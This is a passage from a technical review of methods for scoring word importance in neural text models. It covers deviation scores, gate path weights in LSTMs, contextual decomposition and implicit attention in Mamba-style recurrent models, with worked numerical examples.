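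Something similar may explain why the deviation score was wrong for the phrase "motown sound" in the first version of the 2015 study. In a film review, "sound" can be praise, as in "a sound script", or an ordinary noun. If its use as praise has moved its vector away from those of neutral words, "sound" will also lie far from them in a phrase about music. "Motown" is a rare name, so frequency could distort its score as well. The deviation score cannot correct either problem from context, because it uses the rest of the sentence only to compute the average.

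### Correcting for uneven spread

The plain squared distance treats all the numbers in a vector as equally important and independent of each other. Zelikman (2018), in *Context is Everything*, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which takes account of how much the vectors normally vary in each direction:

$$d(e_i, \bar e) = \sqrt{(e_i - \bar e)^T S^{-1} (e_i - \bar e)}$$

Here $S$ is the covariance of the word vectors in a larger text. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers in the vectors have variances of 4 and 0.25. If a word differs from the average by 1 in both, they contribute equally under the 2015 formula. With Zelikman's correction, their squared contributions are 0.25 and 4, because a difference of 1 is more unusual for the number with the smaller variance.

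This correction solves the problem of scale. If we multiply the first number in every vector by ten, the covariance changes to match and the distance stays the same. Oyama and colleagues' transformed distance also stays the same, provided the context vectors change to keep the model's predictions the same. The covariance correction needs more than one sentence of text, because a handful of words cannot show how 60 or 300 numbers vary together. Zelikman recommends at least 20 sentences.

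Zelikman used the distances to weight the word vectors in a sentence, added them up, and gave the sum to a simple classifier. One version measured each word's distance from the average word vector of a larger text. Another measured it from the average for the sentence itself, which makes it the method closest to the 2015 score. The table compares their accuracy with that of tf-idf, a traditional weighting that favours words common in a document but rare elsewhere.

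| Task | tf-idf | Distance from text average | Distance from sentence average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 73.7% | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.3% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Type of question | 85.0% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Both versions beat tf-idf on the first three tasks, and the choice of average made little difference except for questions. The vectors were pretrained, so distance can be useful outside the setting Li and colleagues restricted it to. But a weighting that builds good sentence vectors doesn't necessarily explain a network, because Zelikman chose the weights and then built the vectors from them, whereas a salience score has to measure how an existing network uses its words.

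### Do networks learn to favour informative words?

Another part of the 2015 hypothesis is that indicator words stand out after many layers, which a distance measured at the input cannot show. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, looked at the output end of sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector so that a computer can compare its meaning with that of other sentences.

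Contrastive training starts from a language model such as BERT and moves the vectors of similar sentences closer together and those of unrelated sentences apart. The training data doesn't label which words matter, but informative words should help the encoder distinguish similar sentences from unrelated ones. If a sentence contains "guitar", a sentence with a similar meaning probably contains related words, while "is" gives little indication of which words a similar sentence would contain.

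Kurita and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure each word's effect on the sentence vector, then checked how closely that effect followed the word's information gain. They computed information gain from which words occur in the same sentence, rather than within a few words of each other. The table shows R² before and after contrastive training for some of their models.

| Starting model | Encoder after training | R² before | R² after |
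|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, vector of a special first token | SimCSE, unsupervised | 0.000 | 0.324 |
| BERT, average of all token vectors | SBERT | 0.244 | 0.229 |
| RoBERTa, average of all token vectors | SRoBERTa | 0.042 | 0.314 |
| MPNet, average of all token vectors | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.006 | 0.216 |

The fit improved for every encoder tested except SBERT, and even in SBERT the effect of a word grew more steeply with its information gain. In the examples, training increased the weight of nouns such as "guitar", "hat" and "horse" and reduced that of "is" and the full stop.

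So a deep network can learn to emphasize informative words without instructions to do so. However, information gain accounted for less than a third of the variation in every contrastive encoder in the table. The scores also depend on the reference input, and Kurita and colleagues tried only one, a sentence of padding tokens. They also didn't measure how far the words lay from an average at the input. The study therefore supports the idea that informative words stand out in the final representation, but it doesn't test the deviation score.

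### Vector length in Transformers

Most Transformers use layer normalization, which removes much of the information in a vector's length. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), although one is ten times as long as the other. The network then multiplies each number in the vector by a learned factor and adds a learned shift.

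Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined this normalization step in GPT-2. Rarer tokens tended to have vectors whose numbers varied more (the rank correlation between frequency and variance was −0.63). Dividing each token vector by its standard deviation made the vectors practically equal in length, so the original differences in length never reach the first attention layer directly.

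Yokoi and colleagues argue that skip-gram gives longer vectors to informative words, but that models trained with an ordinary softmax, including most language models, give longer vectors to *frequent* words. The GPT-2 result conflicts with this claim, because GPT-2 uses an ordinary softmax, yet its rare tokens have the more variable vectors, which usually means longer ones. Anyone using length as a sign of importance therefore has to check whether rare or frequent words have the longer vectors in their model.

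Normalization doesn't remove all information about word frequency. In one of GPT-2's first-layer attention heads, Kamoda and colleagues isolated the part of the attention score that depends only on the token being attended to. This part tended to be larger for rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency, even though the vectors already had equal lengths. They suggest that the model stores something like information gain in the vector other than through its length.

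Distance from the average could still pick up such information, because it also depends on direction. If every vector has the same length $L$ and the sentence average is $m$, the deviation score becomes

$$\lVert e_i - m\rVert^2 = L^2 + \lVert m\rVert^2 - 2\,e_i\cdot m$$

The first two terms are the same for every word, so the word whose vector points least in the direction of the average has the highest score. These calculations don't show whether such words matter more to a Transformer's output.

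Vector length has a different meaning in later layers. Oyama and colleagues extended their theory to the last layer of a language model, where the vector at each position determines the probabilities for a word. The squared distance from a central vector should indicate how much those probabilities differ from a typical distribution. They found an approximately linear relation between the two in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was less distinct than in skip-gram. A long vector here shows that the model is making a specific prediction, but not which input words led to it.

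Some recent work nevertheless uses vector length as a direct measure of importance. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) rank tokens by the length of their vectors in the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. They conclude that this layer gives the most strength to words that carry the content of a sentence. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the three longest vectors are those for "prime", "minister" and "Canada".

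The differences are too small to support this. "Canada" has a length of 21.40 and "of" has 21.38, a gap of about 0.1%. BERT applies layer normalization at the end of each layer, which helps explain why most of the values are so similar. In "Who is the president of France?", the question mark ranks second, ahead of "France". Ghosh and colleagues interpret the question mark as the pivotal element of the question. They also print two sets of lengths for the sentence about Canada, supposedly from the same layer. The question mark has a length of 10.91 in one set and 19.85 in the other, and in the second set "of" is longer than "prime" and "minister".

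*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) returns to distances between input vectors. The method adds up pretrained vectors for the words of a prompt, removes one word at a time, and measures how much the direction and length of the sum change. A third component of the score compares the word's vector with the sum in each dimension. The paper presents the scores as each token's contribution to a language model's predictions, but the method never runs the language model, so a prompt gets the same scores whichever model receives it, even if that model ignores half of the words.

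The published example also can't come from the formulas. The direction score is $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the sum before and after removing a word. A score above 0.5 means that removing the word turns the sum by more than a right angle. This can happen only if the word contributes more than 100% of the sum's length in the sum's original direction. In "The AI system processes natural language effectively", five of the seven words have scores above 0.5, so together they would have to contribute more than 500%. Because all seven contributions must add up to 100%, the other two words would have to make a negative contribution overall, but the scores that Ahmed and colleagues give for them imply that both contributions are positive.

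## What do gates show about which words get through?

The third measure from 2015 uses gates that the network computes as it processes the text, so unlike the deviation score, it reflects word order and context. Li and colleagues built this measure into a new network, described only in the first version of their paper. Later researchers scored words using the gates already in an ordinary LSTM.

### The 2015 gate model

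An LSTM's gates are hard to display because each gate has a separate value for every position in the memory cell. Li and colleagues wanted one number per gate, so they modified a simple recurrent network. At each step, this network combines the previous hidden state $h$ with a vector $x$ from the layer below, which in the bottom layer is the vector of the current word. A gate multiplies each of the two vectors before the network combines them:

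$$h_{\text{new}} = \tanh\big(W[\,m_h h,\; m_x x\,]\big)$$

$$m_h = \sigma\big(U^T W'[h, x]\big), \qquad m_x = \sigma\big(U^T W'[x, h]\big)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. Both gates use the same learned weights, $U$ and $W'$, and differ only in the order of the two vectors.

The dimensions printed in the paper are inconsistent. If $h$ and $x$ have $K$ numbers each, $W'$ maps the $2K$ joined numbers to $K$, so $U$ must have $K$ entries for the product to work, but the paper gives it a length of $2K$.

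With that correction, the formula has a simple consequence. The network applies no other function between $W'$ and $U$, so together they act as one list of $2K$ weights. Let $a$ be the half that multiplies the gated vector and $b$ the half that multiplies its partner. Then

$$m_h = \sigma(a\cdot h + b\cdot x), \qquad m_x = \sigma(a\cdot x + b\cdot h)$$

and $h$ gets the larger gate exactly when $(a-b)\cdot h$ is greater than $(a-b)\cdot x$. In effect, every vector has a fixed rating, and the gates compare the ratings of the two vectors. This matches the assumption Li and colleagues state, that a vector already contains the information about its importance.

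In one example sentence, about hating a movie, the network consistently gave larger gates to sequences that contain "hate", such as "i hate" and "i hate the", than to the words it combined them with. In another, which ends in "amazing", the last step gave a small gate to "the movie i saw yesterday is" and a large one to "amazing".

Li and colleagues point out that these gates give only local evidence, about the two vectors combined at one step. When the network combines "i hate the" with "movie", a large gate on "i hate the" doesn't show which of its three words made the gate large. Multiplying the gates along the path from "hate" to the end of the sentence wouldn't give the share of "hate" that remains, because the network applies $W$ and tanh between one gate and the next.

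The size of a gate can also be misleading, because it doesn't account for the length of the vector the gate multiplies. A gate of 0.3 on a vector of length 3 lets through as much as a gate of 0.9 on a vector of length 1.

The more basic problem is that explaining an existing model with gates requires training a new one. The gates then explain the new network, which may rely on different words even if it makes the same predictions. Gradients don't have this problem, since they can be computed for any differentiable network without retraining.

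### A weight for each word in an ordinary LSTM

Because an LSTM updates its memory cell by addition, it is possible to follow each word's content to the end of the sentence. Levy and colleagues apply the update rule repeatedly to write the final memory as a sum over all the words:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j \circ \tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_j = i_j \circ f_{j+1} \circ f_{j+2} \circ \dots \circ f_T$$

The gate path weight $w_j$ is the input gate at word $j$ multiplied by the forget gate at every later word. The table uses invented gate values to show one position of the memory cell across the sentence "I hate the movie".

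| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | New content | Gate path weight | Part of final memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "hate" | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77 | −0.62 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.01 |
| "movie" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The final memory is −0.48, and most of it comes from "hate". This decomposition is exact, unlike the product of gates in the 2015 model.

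Small changes in forget gates near 1 change the weights a lot. If every forget gate is 0.9, only 12% of a word's content remains after 20 more words, compared with 82% if every forget gate is 0.99.

The weights resemble those of attention, but Levy and colleagues list several differences. A word has a separate weight for every position in the cell, whereas an attention head gives it one weight. An LSTM's weights can only shrink as the network reads on, which favours recent words. They also needn't add up to 1, so in a sentence of 20 words their sum can be as high as 20. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, keeping more of the old state means adding less of the new, so its state is a weighted average.

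### What gate values look like in practice

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) recorded the gate values of LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. They trained the networks on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. For each gate, they measured how often its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the positions they control could hold a value for a long time. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, and no output gate stayed open or closed throughout. The first layer's gates mostly took values between 0.1 and 0.9, and Karpathy and colleagues say they struggled to explain this.

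These statistics are too coarse to show how long a word's influence lasts. Forget gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as "above 0.9", but after 20 steps the first retains 15% of the cell's original value and the second 98%.

Some memory positions had a clear function. One tracked the length of a line. Another stayed on inside quotation marks, even through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back over only 100 characters. But knowing what one position stores doesn't show which words the prediction depends on. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) collected the same statistics for a GRU and called such results "not easy to interpret".

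Li and colleagues noticed a related pattern in their sentiment LSTM, where many values in the hidden state stayed at zero. They attribute this to forget gates of zero. However, a closed forget gate erases only old memory, so for these values to stay at zero, the input gate or output gate must also be nearly closed, or the new content must be close to zero.

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured how long a word affects an LSTM's memory cell, without examining the gates directly. They trained a language model on newspaper text and computed the derivative of each number in the memory cell with respect to each number in the vector of an earlier word. They then averaged these derivatives over the text. The size of the averaged derivatives fell sharply over about five words, but a small effect remained after more than 20.

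This derivative also includes a word's influence on the memory through later gates and later content, which the gate path weight omits. But derivatives with opposite signs cancel in the average, so the average may understate how much the network retains of a particular sentence.

Verwimp and colleagues also compared parts of speech by their immediate effect on the memory. Pronouns had the largest effect, followed by nouns and verbs. In a second model, which used word vectors trained in advance, pronouns still had the largest effect but nouns had the smallest. How strongly a part of speech affects the memory therefore depends on the word vectors as well as on the language.

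### How much of the work do the gates do?

Gate path weights would matter little if the weighted sum played only a small part in the network. Levy and colleagues tested the sum's importance by removing components of an LSTM and training what was left. In one version, they removed the simple recurrent network inside the LSTM by computing the new content from the current word alone, without the previous hidden state.

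The table shows results for language models of two sizes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words.

| Network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Content from the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| Content from the current word only, no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
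| Content and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 |

Removing the inner recurrence slightly improved the predictions, while removing the gates and the memory cell made them much worse. The experimenters used training settings that other researchers had chosen for the full LSTM, so the comparison probably favoured that model. In English–German translation, the full LSTM scored 38.2 on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality (higher is better), compared with 37.8 without the inner recurrence and 26.5 without gates.

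These results suggest that a weighted sum of word contents is enough for most of what an LSTM does. But an ordinary trained LSTM may still depend on its inner recurrence, even though a network trained without it does equally well.

Without the inner recurrence, the content an LSTM writes at "movie" depends only on "movie", so the weight can be attributed to that word. In a full LSTM, the content also depends on the previous hidden state, which contains information about "hate". A high weight for "movie" may then mean that the network stored information about "hate" again.

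Gate path weights have other limits. An LSTM with 60 memory positions produces 60 weights for each word, and averaging them counts a position that determines the prediction the same as one the last layer doesn't use. The weights also leave out the word's content, so a word with a weight of 1 adds nothing if its content is zero.

The weights also don't include a word's effect on earlier words. In the example above, the forget gate at "hate" erased half of what the network had stored for "I", but the weight of "hate" doesn't reflect this. The weights are the same whether we are explaining "very negative" or "very positive".

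### From memory to class score

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, brought the target class into the score. Their simpler version measures how much the memory changes at each word and what that change would be worth to the class at the end of the sentence. With $v_c$ for the last layer's weights for class $c$, the score of word $j$ is

$$s_j = v_c \cdot \big(o_T \circ (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})\big)$$

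The changes add up to the final state, so the word scores add up to the class score, apart from the last layer's constant. Murdoch and Szlam then take the exponential of each score, which turns the sum into a product.

This version ignores what happens to a word's content afterwards. A word that writes strongly to the memory gets a high score even if the next forget gate erases everything it wrote. Their second version corrects this with the gate path weights. It replaces the memory at word $j$ with the part of the *final* memory that comes from the first $j$ words:

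$$s'_j = v_c \cdot \big(o_T \circ (\tanh m_j - \tanh m_{j-1})\big), \qquad m_j = \sum_{k\le j} w_k \circ \tilde{c}_k$$

Take the memory position from the earlier table, and suppose that the output gate is 0.5 and the last layer's weight for "very negative" is −4. The two versions then give these scores:

| Word | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.04 | −0.02 |
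| "hate" | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| "the" | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| "movie" | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Without the correction, "the" gets −0.06, mostly because its forget gate shrank the memory of "hate" a little. The correction attributes that reduction to "hate" instead.

The better version depends on the sentence. Suppose "good" adds a strong positive signal to the memory and a later word's forget gate erases all of it. The uncorrected version gives "good" a high score and the later word an equally large negative one. The corrected version gives both words zero if the later word adds nothing of its own. Those zeros correctly describe what remains in the memory, but they don't show that the later word changed the outcome.

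Murdoch and Szlam compared the versions by using them to find phrases that consistently favoured one class. They then built a simple classifier that searches a text for these phrases in order of score and returns the class of the first match. The phrases for negative film reviews included "pretentious mess" and "never catches fire". They did the same with scores based on the size of the gradient. On a third task, answering questions about films, the phrases pointed to the answer in a Wikipedia article. The table shows the accuracy of these classifiers and of the LSTM itself.

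| Source of the phrases | Yelp reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Questions about films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with the correction | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Scores without the correction | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Size of the gradient | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| The LSTM itself | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |

The correction helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words and many later forget gates can erase what an earlier word contributed. On the treebank's short sentences, the corrected scores did slightly worse than the uncorrected ones, although Murdoch and Szlam write that the correction matched or improved the results everywhere. Both versions clearly beat the gradient.

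The test is indirect because it uses averages over many texts, so a method could give wrong scores in particular sentences and still find good phrases. The phrase classifier's errors also show what a fixed phrase misses. It labelled a review that called a film "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as negative because of the word "mess", while the LSTM labelled it correctly.

### Contextual decomposition

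A score for a single word can't show that "favorite" is positive and that "used to be" reverses it. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed contextual decomposition to score phrases of any length. The method doesn't change the network. It runs the network forward and splits every hidden state and memory cell into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

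The $\beta$ part comes from the chosen phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part involves at least some other words. Applying the last layer's weights to $\beta_T$, the $\beta$ part at the end of the sentence, gives the phrase's contribution to the class score.

The hard part is carrying the split through the gates. A gate applies a sigmoid to a sum of terms from the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state and a constant called the bias. The method first divides the gate's value among these terms by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes.

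The same procedure works for tanh. For example, tanh(1 + 2) is 0.995. Adding the 1 first raises the value from 0 to 0.762, and adding it last raises the value from 0.964 to 0.995. The 1's share is the average of the two changes, 0.396, and the 2's share is the remaining 0.599.

The network then multiplies the gate by the content, and the method multiplies out the sums. Suppose the phrase accounts for 0.5 of an input gate and the other words for 0.2, while the phrase accounts for 0.6 of the content and the other words for −0.3:

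$$(0.5 + 0.2)(0.6 - 0.3) = 0.30 - 0.15 + 0.12 - 0.06 = 0.21$$

Only the first product, 0.30, involves the phrase alone, so it goes to $\beta$. The other three add up to −0.09 and go to $\gamma$. Products of a phrase term and a bias also go to $\beta$. The method leaves the output gate whole, because Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting it didn't improve the results.

In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient × input and the corrected scores of Murdoch and Szlam did not show "favorite" as positive. That isn't necessarily an error, because these methods measure the word's effect in this sentence, where it may well have supported the negative prediction. Contextual decomposition is meant to isolate what the phrase contributes without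 its context.

Phrase scores can also measure an interaction. For a negation, Murdoch and colleagues take the score of the whole phrase and subtract the scores of the negating word and of the phrase it negates. In the earlier "not good" example, the interaction is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2, the same as the second derivative.

They computed this interaction for the treebank's negated phrases. Phrases such as "isn't a bad film", where the negation makes a negative phrase positive, got clearly different values from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". Most of the values were also large compared with those of other short phrases. Occlusion can also score this interaction, but its values for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero. The LSTM had therefore learned something like a rule for negation, which the word scores alone didn't show.

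### Who gets the credit for an interaction?

The split depends on a disputable decision about how to assign the mixed products. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. In "The keys on the table are", "keys" determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the verb comes. If every product that involves other words goes to $\gamma$, the score of "keys" leaves out information that passed through gates set by "on the table".

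They therefore also credit the phrase when it supplies the content and other words supply the gate. In the numerical example, the phrase gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, for a total of 0.42. This is the whole gate, 0.7, times the phrase's content, 0.6, so it follows the same principle as LRP's rule for gates. When the phrase sets the gate and other words supply the content, the product still goes to $\gamma$.

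The scores also depend on how the biases are handled. Murdoch and colleagues always added the bias first when they divided up a gate, because this improved their results. Jumelet and colleagues object that this gives the bias too large a share. They average over all orders instead, which changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

Their main finding was that predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but predictions of singular verbs did not. The network seems to have the singular as a default in its biases, and it needs evidence from the sentence only to choose the plural. Masculine pronouns were a similar default. So a low score for a singular subject doesn't mean the method failed, since the network may have predicted the singular verb without much help from the subject. A method that divides the whole output among the words would hide these defaults.

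Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, use contextual decomposition to measure how strongly two words depend on each other. If $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_{AB}$ are the contributions of word $A$, word $B$ and both together, their measure is

$$\frac{\lVert h_{AB} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{AB}\rVert}$$

The measure is 0 if the two words simply add up, and it is 2 for "not good" in the example above. Among pairs of words the same distance apart in a sentence, it tended to be higher for pairs with a closer grammatical relation. The LSTM had apparently learned to combine words according to grammatical structure, even though it read the text as a plain sequence.

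Saphra and Lopez also identify a weakness of the method. The two parts add up to the network's output with an error of less than 0.001%, but this doesn't show whether the method put the right amount in each part. Changing the words outside the phrase might change $\beta$, although $\beta$ is supposed to depend on the phrase alone.

### Gradients of the gates

Another way to connect gates with a prediction is to differentiate the class score with respect to the gates instead of the word vectors. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, did this for a network that judges how two sentences are related. The update rule for the memory cell shows what such a derivative measures:

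$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial i_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial c_t}\circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial c_t}\circ c_{t-1}$$

If the class score is sensitive to the memory at a given word, the derivative for the input gate is large when the word offers a lot of new content, and the derivative for the forget gate is large when the old memory is large. A gate that is open but has no effect on the prediction gets a derivative of zero, which solves the main problem with raw gate values.

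Ghaeini and colleagues paired a sentence about a kid playing in a garden with three others. The network correctly judged that "A kid is taking a nap in a garden" contradicts the first sentence, that "A kid is having fun in a garden" follows from it, and that "A kid is having fun in a garden with her family" may or may not be true. For each word, they plotted the lengths of the vector of gate values and the vector of their derivatives.

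In the third sentence, the derivatives concentrated on "with her family", the part that makes its truth uncertain. In the sentence about the nap, the network's first LSTM had large derivatives at "taking" and "in". Its second LSTM, which reads the sentence after the network has compared it with the other sentence, had large derivatives mainly at "nap".

The same network also uses attention. Its attention weights looked similar for all three sentences, even though its three answers were different, but the derivatives with respect to the attention scores differed. So how much of a signal a gate or an attention weight lets through may reveal little about why the network chose one answer over another.

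The evidence is a few selected examples, as in the 2015 study. The lengths also discard the sign, so they don't show whether opening a gate further would raise or lower the score. The derivative treats the gate as free to move, but a gate close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to changes in the words, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

### Gates in newer recurrent models

A Transformer's attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) is one of the newer recurrent models whose computation grows only in proportion to length. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unroll Mamba's central layer the way Levy and colleagues unrolled the LSTM.

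For each number in a token's vector, the layer keeps a small state $h_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the weight of token $j$ in the output at token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,\big(\bar{A}_i\,\bar{A}_{i-1}\cdots\bar{A}_{j+1}\big)\,\bar{B}_j$$

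This is a gate path weight with one more factor. $\bar{B}_j$ acts as the input gate, each $\bar{A}$ as a forget gate, and $C_i$ as the output gate. Only $\bar{A}$ stays between 0 and 1, so these weights, unlike an LSTM's, can be negative.

Mamba also links forgetting and writing through a positive number $\Delta_t$, which the network computes for each token. The factor $\bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$ sets how much of the old state remains, and $\bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$ sets how strongly the token is written. If $A = -1$, a token with $\Delta_t = 0.1$ leaves 90% of the old state and writes little, while a token with $\Delta_t = 2$ leaves 14% and writes twenty times as much for the same $B_t$. One token with a large $\Delta_t$ can therefore nearly erase what the state held from earlier tokens.

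The layer avoids one of the problems with LSTM weights because its gates and content don't depend on the previous state, much as in the version where Levy and colleagues computed both from the current word alone. Within the layer, $\alpha_{ij}$ is exactly what the state carries from position $j$ to position $i$. But a language model stacks many such layers, and above the first, the vector at a position already contains information from earlier tokens.

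There are also far more weights than anyone can inspect. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has around a hundred times as many weight matrices as a Transformer layer, multiplied again by the size of the state. They average the matrices within each layer and multiply the averages across layers to get one score per token. These scores are the same for every target class. A second version also multiplies each layer's average by the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's output, and keeps only the positive values.

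As with LRP's rule for gates, a word gets no credit for changing how much of another word the model stores.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the weight matrix to include the two parts of Mamba that the first analysis left out. Before the central layer, Mamba mixes each token with a few of its neighbours, and after that layer, another gate multiplies the output at each position.

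They also derive weights for other recurrent models. Griffin, from Google DeepMind, multiplies the old state by a forget gate $a_t$ and the new input by an input gate and by $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$. A position that keeps more of its old state therefore takes in less new input. With the input gate fully open and a constant forget gate of 0.9, a token's weight after 20 steps is 0.44 × 0.12 = 0.05. With a forget gate of 0.99, it is 0.14 × 0.82 = 0.12. In an LSTM, the same gates would give weights of 0.12 and 0.82, a much larger difference.

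In the version of RWKV they analyse, the rate of forgetting is a learned constant that doesn't depend on the text. Each token has its own strength, and the model divides by the total to form a weighted average. A word in RWKV can therefore outweigh its neighbours, but unlike a word in Mamba or an LSTM, it can't change how quickly the model forgets earlier ones.

Zimerman and colleagues tested the scores on text in two ways. The activation test starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first. If the scores are good, the model should quickly return to the correct answer. The pruning test removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should change the output as little as possible if the scores are good. They used Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

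Including the rest of the Mamba block raised the activation results from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939. It reduced the pruning error by 10% and 13%. (A caption in the paper reverses which direction is better, but the text makes clear that these are improvements.) The comparison includes only the old and new versions of the method, so it doesn't show whether either beats a plain gradient.

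On IMDB film reviews, the new version again did better than the old one for Mamba. RWKV's results were similar to those for Mamba and for BERT with an established attention-based method. For Griffin, Zimerman and colleagues show only pictures of the weights.

A test on images shows how much the product of gates misses by itself. Zimerman and colleagues used the scores to separate the main object from its background. With the full weight matrix, 79.6% of the pixels were labelled correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.1% without the final gate, 70.0% without the mixing of neighbours, and 72.4% with the central layer alone.

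They also used the scores to improve a model's answers with AMPLIFY, which adds information from word scores to the examples in a prompt. The scores came from a smaller Mamba model. On Snarks, a test of recognizing sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.5% without AMPLIFY to 53.1% with the old scores and 56.2% with the new ones. For the larger model on questions of common sense, the old and new scores both gave 56.1%. Such gains show that the scores pick out words that are useful in a prompt, but not that the smaller model relied on those words, because a word can help one model even if another ignored it.

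## Do the three measures agree on the same sentence?

The sentence "I hate Motown" is short enough to score by hand. Give each word a vector of two numbers: a sentiment value, which is negative for negative words, and a music value, which is large for words about music. A simplified LSTM reads the words in order and updates its memory by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t$$

Each gate is a single fixed number, and the new content is the word vector itself. The score for "negative" is the sentiment value in the final memory with its sign flipped, so the music value doesn't affect the classification.

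| | "I" | "hate" | "Motown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | (0.1, 0) | (−1, 0.2) | (0.2, 2) |
| Input gate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Forget gate | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gate path weight | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | −0.009 | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Deviation score | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Length of the vector passed on | 0.009 | 0.83 | 1.21 |

The gate path weight of "I", for example, is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. The last row shows the length of each word vector times its gate path weight, which is the amount of the word that remains in the memory. The final memory is (−0.681, 1.362), so the score for "negative" is 0.681.

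The deviation score and the amount passed on both rank "Motown" first, because its music value is so large. If we drop the music values, the deviation scores become 0.11, 0.59 and 0.19, the amounts passed on become 0.009, 0.81 and 0.12, and both measures rank "hate" first. This correction has to come from outside the two measures, because neither uses the classifier's weights.

The gradient and the gate path weight agree exactly. With fixed gates, the final memory is the sum of the word vectors multiplied by their gate path weights $w_j$. If $v$ is the read-out vector, the list of weights that the classifier applies to the memory, then

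$$S = v\cdot\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = w_j\,v$$

Here the read-out vector $v$ is (−1, 0), which has length 1, so each gradient's length equals the gate path weight. A longer $v$ would multiply every gradient by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the agreement between the gradient and the gate path weight isn't independent evidence that "hate" matters, because both scores come from the same product of gates.

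The measures can also disagree if each position in the memory has its own gates, as in an ordinary LSTM. Suppose "hate" has path weights of 0.9 for sentiment and 0.1 for music, while "Motown" has 0.2 and 1.0. The average path weight is higher for "Motown" (0.6 versus 0.5), but the gradient is longer for "hate" (0.9 versus 0.2).

Only gradient × input shows that "Motown" counts slightly against the class. The word's sentiment value is positive, so it lowers the "negative" score by 0.12. Because this network is linear, the three gradient × input values add up to 0.681, and occlusion with a vector of zeros or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) without its small stabilizing constant would give the same values.

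### When the gates depend on the words

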